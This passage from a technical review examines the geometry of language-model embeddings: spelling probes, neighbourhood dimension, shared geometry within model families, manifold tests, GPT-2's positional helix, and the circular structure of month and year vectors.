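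A token's nearest neighbours carry some information that distinguishes synonyms from antonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared the cosine similarities of synonym pairs and antonym pairs, and found a modest difference in Pythia's embedding layer that disappeared in the layers above.

### Spelling

A model receives a token's index rather than its letters, yet token embeddings contain some information about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) introduced a probe that is trained on part of the vocabulary to spell tokens letter by letter from their embeddings alone, then tested on the rest. According to *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 are enough to spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

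In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) used a simpler probe that predicts whether a token contains a given letter. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe could do well by detecting length alone. To prevent this, Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. The probe was then right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the matching, all three figures were two to four points higher.

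A small GPT-style model was trained on altered text to find out where the information comes from. With normal text, the probe reached 66.7%. Replacing each token's string with a fixed random string, which keeps the grammar but breaks any link between spelling and meaning, lowered accuracy to 53.8%. The probe still reached 58.2% in a separate test that replaced every letter at random, which should have removed all regularities. The remaining information came from the tokenizer, which merges letters in a fixed order of priority, so the letters at the end of one token affect which tokens can follow it. A model trained on the same scrambled text with whole words as tokens scored 50.0%.

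The full spelling is harder to recover. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters of a token. In three of four models, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. The models themselves spell much better. LLaMA3-8B, for instance, spelled 94.4% of tokens correctly, and probes on its activations improved sharply a little before the middle of the network. Later layers therefore seem to supply most of the spelling.

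Hiraoka and Inui used a nonlinear probe because a linear one could not extract the letters from the embeddings. A PCA plot is also a linear projection, so colouring its dots by letter is unlikely to show a clear pattern. For spelling, a probe's accuracy would be more informative than a plot.

### Which tokens have coherent neighbourhoods?

Some tokens, mainly single letters and word fragments, have neighbours with similar spelling. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, looked for a number that would predict which tokens have neighbours with related meanings. They ran PCA on each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the components needed to keep 95% of the variance. They call this count the token's intrinsic dimension. These are some of their examples from GPT-2 medium, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates.

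| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55, 59 |
| police | 577 | Police, cops, Officers, RCMP, NYPD |
| East | 596 | east, Eastern, West, Northeast |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota, Chevrolet |
| Random vector | 605 ± 7.3 | ranch, aval, neighb, Station |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zig, zipper |
| acial | 626 | racial, acebook, aces, acist |
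| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip, Sov |

Tokens with values below the random baseline tend to have neighbours with related meanings, while tokens above it have neighbours that share letters or have no obvious connection. The pattern is plausible, but Lee and colleagues judged the lists by eye, and some of the differences are small. For example, the neighbours of "Nissan" are very clearly related, yet its value is within one standard deviation of the random baseline.

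They also conclude from these numbers that the embeddings lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The absolute values support this only weakly. Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 1,024 directions scored just 611 by the same procedure, presumably because 1,200 points are too few to show that the variances are equal. The values also change with the number of neighbours and the variance threshold, so they are mainly useful for comparisons made with the same settings.

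### What do models of one family share?

A model family here means models of different sizes that share a tokenizer, so their vectors can be compared token by token. Lee and colleagues took the same 20,000 tokens from each model, computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors within each model, and correlated the resulting matrices between models. This method works even when the models' vectors have different numbers of coordinates, and it doesn't require rotating the vectors to align them.

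The four sizes of GPT-2 correlated strongly with one another, but the Gemma 2 models did not. The larger Llama 3 models (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B) have untied embeddings. Their unembeddings correlated strongly with those of the other models in the family, but their input embeddings did not. A pattern in the cosines of Llama 3 8B's input matrix may therefore be absent from the 70B model's, even though the two models use the same vocabulary.

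Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. Random starting positions could account for some of it. Papadimitriou and Prince found that rarer words in their untied models kept traces of their initial arrangement, and the input vectors of Lopardo and colleagues' OLMo model had also moved little from their starting values. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so the cosines of most pairs in a random sample would still partly reflect those random starting positions. This explanation would also fit the high correlations among tied models, whose rows are updated at every step.

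Agreement was better among close neighbours. Lee and colleagues tested this with locally linear embedding, which rebuilds each vector $e_i$ from its ten nearest neighbours by choosing weights that minimise

$$\Big\lVert e_i - \sum_j w_{ij}\, e_j \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

Rotating, rescaling or shifting all the vectors leaves the weights unchanged, so they can be compared directly across models. For most tokens, two models of the same family gave similar weights, and the same trend held for Llama 3's input embeddings and for Gemma 2. Two models can give similar weights for a token only if the token has many of the same neighbours in both. Some of the agreement may come from variants of a word, since " run" and "Run" are obvious neighbours for "run" in any model. A few tokens showed no agreement, and Lee and colleagues suspect these are under-trained.

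They then used the shared geometry to transfer steering vectors. A steering vector is one that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. With the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens, $u_S(t)$ in the source model and $u_T(t)$ in the target, they fitted the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert A\,u_S(t) - u_T(t)\rVert^2 .$$

If $v$ steers the source model, they add a multiple of $Av$ to the target's activations. At the output, this changes the score of token $t$ in proportion to

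$$u_T(t)\cdot Av \;\approx\; A\,u_S(t)\cdot Av,$$

and if $A$ preserves lengths and angles, the right-hand side equals $u_S(t)\cdot v$. The transferred vector then favours the same tokens as the original. In practice the vectors act at earlier layers, but because layers only add to the activation, part of the change can survive to the end.

Lee and colleagues transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, between Llama 3 models and measured how the models' answers to two-choice questions changed. They also transferred vectors that reduce toxic text between GPT-2 models of different sizes. In most cases a transferred vector had a similar effect to the target model's own. This is good evidence that the shared geometry has a practical use, but for the untied Llama models the evidence concerns the unembedding matrices, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the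 input matrices would work as well.

### Do the embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

A manifold is a shape that, up close, looks flat and has the same number of dimensions around every point. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, but a ball with a thread attached is not a manifold, because the number of dimensions changes where the thread meets the ball. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the neighbourhoods of individual tokens fit this description in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*.

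The test begins with the distances between all pairs of input embeddings. For a chosen token, one counts the tokens $N(r)$ within a radius $r$ and repeats the count as $r$ grows. If the tokens fill a $d$-dimensional surface evenly, the count grows as $r^d$, and therefore

$$\log N(r) = d\,\log r + \text{constant}.$$

The dimension is the slope of a plot of $\log N$ against $\log r$, where $N$ is the number of tokens within radius $r$ of the chosen token. For example, if there are 10 tokens within a radius of 2 and 80 within a radius of 4, doubling the radius multiplies the count by $8 = 2^3$, so the slope is 3. If the slope changes along the plot by more than chance would explain, at a significance level of 0.001, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token.

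Some changes of slope have a harmless explanation. Points scattered over a long narrow strip fill an area at small radii, which gives a slope of 2. Once the radius exceeds the strip's width, new points are added only along the strip's length, and the slope drops to 1. Robinson and colleagues allow for this with a broader hypothesis, the fibre bundle, in which small-scale variation surrounds a larger shape in the same way everywhere. In a fibre bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows but can't rise, so a significant rise rejects this hypothesis too.

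The tests covered GPT-2, Llemma (a model for mathematics), Mistral and Pythia. The chance column below gives the number of manifold rejections expected at the 0.001 significance level if every neighbourhood were regular, without correction for testing many tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Fibre-bundle rejections | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, large radii |
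|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The number of manifold rejections is close to what chance would produce. Robinson and colleagues write that their p-values account for multiple testing, and if the correction covers the whole vocabulary, the chance column doesn't apply. Even if the p-values are uncorrected, a few are too small to dismiss as chance. GPT-2's smallest, for " Xan", is about 0.00000003. Multiplying it by the 50,257 tokens tested gives 0.0014, and the smallest p-value in each of the other models also stays below 0.01 after the same correction. The whole set can't be a manifold of the assumed kind if even one token is irregular, so the main claim still holds, but the full lists of irregular tokens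 may be mostly false positives.

Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, according to Robinson and colleagues, but apart from a few characters that the published lists don't print, the two models have no irregular token in common. Two random selections of 33 and 40 tokens out of 32,016 would almost never overlap either, so this is weak evidence for Robinson and colleagues' conclusion that training leaves a distinctive mark on each model's embeddings.

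The median dimensions at small radii differ far more, at 4,096 and 48, but these estimates are fragile. Llemma's median and both its quartiles equal the number of coordinates in its vectors, which looks more like a ceiling in the method than a measurement. GPT-2's 389 has to come from a very narrow range of distances, because at that slope a radius 2.8% larger would take the count from one token to the entire vocabulary. The figures are also hard to compare with Lee and colleagues' intrinsic dimension, because a thin wire bent through many directions has a slope of 1 but needs many PCA components.

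A token that fails the test may sit at a singularity, such as a sharp point or a place where shapes of different dimension meet, or it may sit on a surface that is smooth but strongly curved. The theory behind the test holds only for radii that are small compared with the curvature, and Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true limit is smaller, a token on a smooth surface can fail. In a sense some smooth surface always fits, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so the useful question is whether a gently curved surface fits. Passing the test doesn't prove that the surface is smooth, since an irregularity may be too slight to detect.

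The result is a reason not to assume that the tokens form one smooth sheet, even if a t-SNE or UMAP map looks like one. The test doesn't rule out smooth curves within a small group of tokens, such as the months, because it counts every token within the radius, not just those in the group.

Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable outputs. They support this with a theorem that gives conditions under which singularities in the input carry through to the output. Based on the small-radius dimensions, Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions but GPT-2 and Llemma do not. The theorem covers "generic" transformers, meaning almost all possible ones in the mathematical sense, so a trained model could be an exception. Robinson and colleagues did not test the prediction and leave that to future experiments.

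## What shape does token position take?

GPT-2's position embeddings come close to a smooth curve, although token embeddings may not form a smooth surface. In three dimensions, the curve is a helix, and the positions follow it in order.

### The helix in GPT-2

Ning and colleagues trace the finding to work by Adam Scherlis in 2022 and Adam Yedidia in 2023. The earliest plots showed a single coordinate of the position matrix $P$ at each of the 1,024 positions, without any projection. For many coordinates, the line looks somewhat like a sine wave. Two such waves a quarter of a cycle apart form a circle when plotted against each other, and adding a third coordinate that changes steadily stretches the circle into a helix.

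Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to $P$ in the smallest GPT-2. The first three principal components explained about 90% of the variance. He left out position 0, which is an outlier, and found that position 1023 is another, though he doesn't know why. The first hundred or so positions also stray from the helix. Of nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, all but GPT-2 XL had a clear helix, though the Stanford curves were shakier and had more loops.

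PCA produces waves from almost any smooth sequence, so this picture alone would be weak evidence. The waves in single coordinates and cosine heatmaps are better evidence because neither involves PCA. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine between every pair of position embeddings and averaged the results by distance. In every size of GPT-2, similarity falls with distance and then rises again, as expected on a helix, where points a full turn apart can have similar directions.

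Not all other models with learned position embeddings share the pattern. In Meta's OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model resembles GPT-2, but the 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones do not. Galactica, which was trained on academic papers, has the oscillation in its smaller versions, while similarity in the 6.7-billion-parameter version declines more steadily. Luo and Love also examined models with the smallest GPT-2's architecture, trained on neuroscience articles. In these, similarity between positions declined weakly over about 450 positions, dipped below zero and returned to zero. The helix is therefore a property of particular training runs, and Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillation is useful or an artefact.

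In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and adds a learned position embedding to each. Their similarity maps of these embeddings showed that nearby patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. The model received the patches as a single numbered sequence, so it had learned the two-dimensional layout from the images.

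### How attention can count backwards on a helix

The original transformer of 2017 had fixed position vectors made of sine and cosine waves at many frequencies, and *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) compared them with the learned vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each sine–cosine pair places position $i$ on a circle at the angle $\omega i$. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the identity that makes this useful:

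$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega(i+k)\\ \sin\omega(i+k)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega k & -\sin\omega k\\ \sin\omega k & \cos\omega k\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega i\\ \sin\omega i\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix depends on the step $k$ but not on the starting position $i$, so moving three places forward is the same rotation everywhere in the text. On a helix, the same move is that rotation plus a fixed shift along the axis.

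An attention head can perform the rotation with its query and key weights. Suppose they turn the query back by $\omega k$ and leave the keys alone. If the circle has radius $r$, the positional score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=r^2\cos\big(\omega(i-k-j)\big),$$

which is highest at $j=i-k$, exactly $k$ places back. The same score recurs one full turn earlier, but the shift along the helix's axis can tell the turns apart. A straight line wouldn't allow this. If the position vectors lay on a line, the score for a given query would rise or fall steadily with $j$, so the highest score would always be at one end of the text seen so far.

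*Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out that the dot product of two of the original fixed vectors depends only on the distance between them, but that the query and key matrices destroy this property in practice. Arbitrary matrices would destroy it, but suitable ones can preserve it and change the distance at which the dot product peaks. *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) reports that trained heads do something similar. The learned position embeddings contain wave-like components that reach the queries and keys, where the head shifts their phases so that attention concentrates on nearby tokens.

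The resulting patterns are much the same at every position. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, *positional kernels of attention heads* finds that head 7 attends to nearby tokens, head 9's preference fades slowly with distance, and head 5 spreads its attention almost evenly. Head 7's token scores also matched consecutive word fragments, so its position and token terms suit the same task. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes heads for $k=1$ and $k=2$ in a small two-layer model.

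A slow helix is poor at exact counting, though. Suppose one turn takes 500 positions. The position next to the target then scores $\cos(2\pi/500)\approx 0.99992$ times as much as the target, and the head would have to multiply the scores by more than 12,000 (with $r=1$) to give the target even 2.7 times its neighbour's attention. Consistent with this, replacing each group of ten neighbouring rows of $P$ with their average barely changes the predictions of the smallest GPT-2.

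GPT-2's early previous-token heads seem to use a different method. Their queries point along the curve instead of at a place on it, so the attention score near the current token rises with position. With 500 positions to a turn, neighbouring scores differ by about 0.0126, which is 160 times the difference in the first scheme. GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so the current token would have the highest score nearby. But these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one, which leaves the previous token as the best match. The heads read the curve from activations, to which earlier layers have added their own positional information.

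### Keeping position and token apart

GPT-2 adds the token embedding and the position embedding, so if the two shared directions, one token at position 3 might give nearly the same sum as a different token at position 8.

*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the highest cosine between a token embedding and a position embedding is 0.15, for a glitch token. The two sets of vectors therefore hardly interfere, but this does not show that training separated them, because random vectors would give a similar result. With about 51 million token–position pairs and random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine would be around 0.2, or somewhat lower if, as here, neighbouring position vectors are alike.

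Comparing the directions in which token and position embeddings vary gives better evidence of separation. In a reply to a reader, Yedidia plotted both along the helix's three directions and found that little of the token embeddings' length lies in those directions. Readers can check this in another model by drawing the same scatter plot, with tokens in one colour and positions in another.

Gibson's other finding concerns length. In the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, the norms of the position embeddings vary only moderately after the first hundred positions. This matters because the normalisation layer divides by the length of the whole sum. Leaving out constants, the token's part of the normalised vector is

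$$\frac{E[t_i]}{\lVert E[t_i]+P[i]\rVert}\approx\frac{E[t_i]}{\sqrt{\lVert E[t_i]\rVert^2+\lVert P[i]\rVert^2}},$$

where the approximation holds if the two vectors are at right angles. For example, a token embedding of length 4 and a position embedding of length 3 give a sum of length 5, and the token's part has length 0.8 after normalisation. If the position embedding somewhere else had length 7, the same token's part would have length 0.5 there. A constant norm prevents this, so a token looks the same to the first layer almost wherever it stands. The early positions, whose norms vary more, are an exception.

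### Separating position from context in later layers

From the first attention layer on, token and position are no longer two separate tables. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, recover the positional part by averaging. They run many texts through a model and write the activation at position $t$ of text $c$, at a given layer, as

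$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over the positions of text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains.

For example, suppose one coordinate has the values 1 and 5 at the two positions of one text, and 3 and 11 at the same positions of another. The overall mean is 5. The position averages are 2 and 8, so the position parts are −3 and 3. The text averages are 3 and 7, so the context parts are −2 and 2. The second text's last value is then $11=5+3+2+1$, where the final 1 is the residual.

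Each part needs a different plot. The position parts form a continuous curve, often a spiral, when projected with PCA. The context parts form clusters, which appear as bright squares in a cosine heatmap. Song and Zhong drew one heatmap from 128 positions and four documents, with 32 sequences from each document. The block for positions varies smoothly, the block for contexts contains four bright squares, and the blocks that compare positions with contexts are close to zero. They plotted the residuals least, although the residuals are not small and contain information about individual tokens.

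Their averages over layers, measured on web text, differ a good deal between models.

| Model | Position method | Estimated dimensions of position part | Relative strength of position part | Context cosine, same cluster | Context cosine, different clusters | Overlap of position and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
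| BLOOM | Distance penalty in attention | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.158 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.190 |

Song and Zhong conclude that position and context are nearly at right angles. They put the overlap between random vectors at about 0.1. Against that baseline, the claim holds well for GPT-2 and BERT but not for BLOOM and Llama 2, whose average overlaps are higher and vary widely between layers.

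The strength column divides the largest singular value of the position parts by that of all the centred activations. It compares only the strongest directions, so GPT-2's 0.84 doesn't mean that position makes up 84% of an activation. GPT-2's ratio is 1.000 at the input, which means that the strongest direction of variation in its input vectors is positional. The first axis of a PCA on the sums $E[t_i]+P[i]$ should therefore show position, not meaning. The ratio falls to 0.075 by the last layer.

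The spiral in later layers could be left over from the input, because each sub-block adds its output to its input, which could preserve a copy of $P$. Song and Zhong think this can't explain the spiral, because activations after GPT-2's first layer are about 11 times as long as the input vectors and almost at right angles to them. But their test can't exclude copying. If an activation 11 times as long as the input contained an unchanged copy of it, and the rest of the activation were at right angles to that copy, the cosine between activation and input would still be only about 0.09.

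The curve persists when BLOOM's input is random tokens, so it does not depend on meaningful text, though it does depend on the training data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems, its heatmap of position parts was broken into irregular patches. The ten lowest frequencies explained about 50% of that heatmap, compared with over 99% for GPT-2.

The split also helps explain attention patterns. With $p$ for the position part, $c$ for context and residual together, and the mean left out, a head's score becomes

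$$s_{ij}=p_iWp_j^{\top}+p_iWc_j^{\top}+c_iWp_j^{\top}+c_iWc_j^{\top}.$$

Plotting the four terms as separate heatmaps shows which one produces a given attention pattern. In the examples Song and Zhong chose, the first term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens, and the last accounts for attention to identical tokens and to tokens that the model is about to copy.

### What remains to plot in rotary models?

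A reader of Yedidia's post shared plots in which the "positional embeddings" of Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M seemed to use every dimension. Another reader replied that these models use rotary encoding and have no position matrix. The first reader had probably plotted the rotary values.

In a rotary model, position enters only when a head compares two tokens. As *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* shows, the rotations of query and key combine into one that depends on the offset between them:

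$$s_{ij}=x_i\,W_Q\,R_{j-i}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_j^{\top}.$$

The rotation $R$ is built into the architecture, whereas GPT-2's heads have to obtain it from the helix. A plot of $R$ therefore shows a design decision, not something the model learned.

Activations can still contain absolute position, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one first-layer head can recover it. In the proof's construction, all the keys are identical, so the head at the $t$-th token spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens. If the first token passes on a 1 and the others pass on 0, the result is $1/t$, which is different for every position.

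Ning and colleagues looked for such information in LLaMA-7B, with GPT-2 for comparison. They used books published before 1919, taking 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA and 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. They kept the activations from the middle blocks, which they define, somewhat arbitrarily, as blocks 6 to 27 of LLaMA's 0 to 31 and blocks 2 to 8 of GPT-2's 0 to 11. (They name the second model as GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 blocks. Twelve blocks would fit the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so the size of the model in their plots is uncertain.)

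Converting the activations to unit length and averaging them over passages and blocks gives one vector per position. In GPT-2, a clear pattern is visible in all fifteen pairs of the first six PCA components. In LLaMA, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later positions. The tail is visible in the first few components, but pairs of later components show only a shapeless cloud.

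Rotary encoding might produce the tail, but so might averaging. As the number of earlier tokens grows, each new one changes an average over them less, so the outputs of attention could become more alike at later positions. The signal $1/t$, for example, falls from 1 to 0.5 between the first two tokens, but only from 0.001 to 0.000999 between the 1,000th and 1,001st. Plotted on a line, it would give a long tail and a dense clump. Ning and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two explanations with their plots, because the rotation acts only inside the attention heads, where it mixes with the content of the tokens. Comparing LLaMA with a similar model trained without position encoding would help, since only the averaging effect would remain in that model.

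Part of the cloud may also come from passage content that averaging did not remove. Averaging over 64 unrelated passages reduces the effect of their content only about eightfold. Song and Zhong averaged over 6,400 sequences, which reduces it about 80-fold, and they describe a continuous curve in Llama 2 as well. The two studies used different versions of the model and different lengths of text, so the amount of averaging is only one possible reason for the difference.

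### The first position

In both models that Ning and colleagues studied, the activations at position 0 are far longer than those at any other position. This effect comes mainly from the position rather than from the special marker that began all of LLaMA's training texts. When the researchers tested single tokens at position 0, the great majority of LLaMA's vocabulary produced very long activations.

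The long vectors appear after the first few blocks and shrink again in the last ones. LLaMA's input vectors don't encode position, so the model has to compute which token is first. Ning and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, but the first token is the only one restricted to attending to itself, which could distinguish it from the others. Earlier work they cite suggests that the long vectors act as a constant offset for later computation.

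The vector at position 0 can dominate a PCA plot, so Ning and colleagues leave it out of many of theirs. Song and Zhong also remove the first token, which draws a large share of attention.

### Positions that the model works out for itself

Positions other than a token's index can matter. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* suggests that models may compute "emergent" positions, such as being the second name in a sentence or the fourth word. It cites heads that pass on information about where a name stands in a sentence. This information still worked when researchers moved it between prompts in which the names had different token indices, so it can't have been the token index.

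Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how a model predicts line breaks in text with lines of fixed width. The model adds up token lengths to track how many characters the current line contains, and compares this with the width of the previous line to estimate how much room is left. It combines this estimate with the word it would otherwise write next to predict whether a line break comes first. In a plot, the same activations could look shapeless when coloured by token index, but colouring them by character count might reveal an orderly sequence.

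## Why do months, years and numbers form circles and waves?

The vectors for words that name ordered things form curves, much as those for positions do. A model's vectors for the months form a ring in calendar order when plotted, with December next to January. Those for historical years form an open curve that ripples through several dimensions. The vectors for whole-number tokens contain patterns that repeat every two, five or ten numbers.

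The number patterns come mainly from input matrices, but most plots of months and years show activations. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plot the years 1900 to 1999 from layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2, and the months and weekdays from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, which splits each activation into a small number of active features. Joshua Engels and colleagues had already plotted the months and weekdays this way and found flat rings, but a third PCA component shows that both rings also weave up and down. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits rings for weekdays and months to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

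In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circles and waves from how often words occur near one another. They prove their results for word embeddings like those of word2vec, a method that predates transformers. Like a transformer's input embeddings, these give each word one vector regardless of context, but they are learned only from pairs of nearby words.

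### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart in Wikipedia and give closer pairs more weight. If two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from that:

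$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts gets a value of 2/3, and one that occurs half as often gets −2/3. These values are close to the natural logarithms of the two ratios, 0.69 and −0.69.

Training word2vec is approximately equivalent to finding the matrix $W$, with one row per word, that minimises

$$\lVert WW^{\top} - M\rVert^2 .$$

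The dot product of two words' vectors should therefore match their entry in $M$. With 25,000 words and far fewer dimensions, an exact match is impossible. The best compromise keeps the eigenvectors $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ and gives word $i$ the vector

$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots\big).$$

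Predicting a PCA plot of the months therefore requires centring the block of $M$ that holds the twelve months and finding its eigenvectors.

### Why even spacing gives waves

The central assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and February have the same entry as June and July, or December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Here, $C(d)$ is the entry for two months $d$ months apart, and the months are numbered from 0 to 11.

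Now take a wave that completes $n$ cycles in a year, with the value $\cos(2\pi nj/12)$ at month $j$, and multiply it by the matrix. Row $i$ of the result is

$$\sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n(i+d)}{12} \;=\; \Big[\sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi nd}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi ni}{12}.$$

The sum runs over the twelve possible shifts $d$. Expanding the cosine on the left also gives sine terms, but these cancel because $C$ is the same for a step forwards and a step backwards. Multiplying the wave by the matrix therefore only scales it by the factor in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector with that factor as its eigenvalue $\lambda_n$.

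The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Each frequency below six cycles a year therefore fills two PCA components with equal variance, which together place month $i$ at

$$\sqrt{\lambda_n}\,\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi ni}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi ni}{12}\Big),$$

apart from a constant that is the same for all months. For $n=1$, these are twelve points at steps of 30 degrees around a circle. For $n=2$, the steps are 60 degrees, so the months go round twice and January lands on July.

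The argument applies to any set of evenly spaced items whose dot products depend on distance, regardless of what the items mean or what a ring might be useful for. GPT-2's position embeddings roughly fit that description, so the same algebra helps explain why their PCA components look like waves.

### The ring of months

Which frequency has the most variance depends on how $C$ falls with distance. In Wikipedia, the fall is close to exponential. Karkada and colleagues put the year on a scale of length 2, so that one month is 1/6, and use $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$ for words a distance $\Delta$ apart. They sum this over repeats of the calendar, because April comes three months after one January and nine months before the next. For a large set of evenly spaced words, the squared amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles is then

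$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

This formula is a limit that holds as the set grows without bound. For a set of $L$ words, the exact version is

$$a_n^2=\frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(2\pi n/L)+q^2}, \qquad q=e^{-2/(\sigma L)}.$$

As an illustration, take $\sigma=1$, which means that the exponential falls to 37% of its starting value over half a year.

| Cycles per year | Squared amplitude, large-set limit | Squared amplitude, 12 months |
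|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.028 |

The first frequency has about 3.5 times the variance of the second, so PCA puts its cosine and sine on the first two axes and the plot is a circle.

With $\sigma=1$, the circle captures about 61% of the total variance, and the rest is in waves of two to six cycles a year. A third axis adds one of the two-cycle waves, which rises and falls twice around the ring with an amplitude about half the circle's radius. The result is a saddle shaped like a Pringle crisp, as Karkada and colleagues found in their plots.

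The flat ring also exaggerates how alike neighbouring months are. They are 30 degrees apart on the ring, which is a cosine of 0.87, but their cosine in all eleven dimensions is 0.52. A heatmap of centred cosines would show 0.52, so the two kinds of plot can differ even when both are correct.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the months analysis on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Averages by distance explained 87% of the variation between individual pairs of months. The median step between months was 31 degrees in the plane for one cycle a year (30 predicted) and 66 degrees in the plane for two cycles (60 predicted). The month vectors in these two planes had an average cosine of 0.96 with their predicted positions, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

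### Sequences with two ends

Years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. Karkada and colleagues show that the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but the two ends of the range determine which frequencies are allowed. For a range again of length 2 and $\sigma=1$, the first three waves complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles, and their squared amplitudes are about 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08, so they don't come in equal pairs.

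The first component rises from old years to recent ones over most of the range. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends, or the reverse. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe, and further components add the ripples. The bend is therefore not evidence that the earliest and latest years have something in common.

Plotting other pairs of components gives more elaborate figures. For the months, plotting a one-cycle wave against a two-cycle wave gives a Lissajous curve, which can be a parabola or a figure of eight depending on where in their cycles the two waves start. For months and dates, the starting points are arbitrary because PCA can rotate the axes freely within a pair of components with equal variance. A figure of eight in components 1 and 4 is therefore the same ring seen from a different angle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in word embeddings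 for the 365 dates of the year and for the years 1700 to 2020.

The ripples make it easier to read off a word's place in the sequence. A linear probe estimates that place with a weighted sum of the waves it receives. For a ring with very many words, the first pair of components leaves about 39% of the variance in place unexplained, mostly because the numbering jumps from its highest value back to its lowest at one point on the ring. The first three pairs together leave about 17%. When Karkada and colleagues trained probes on the years 1900 to 2020, the training error also fell as they added components.

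### Removing the evidence that months go together

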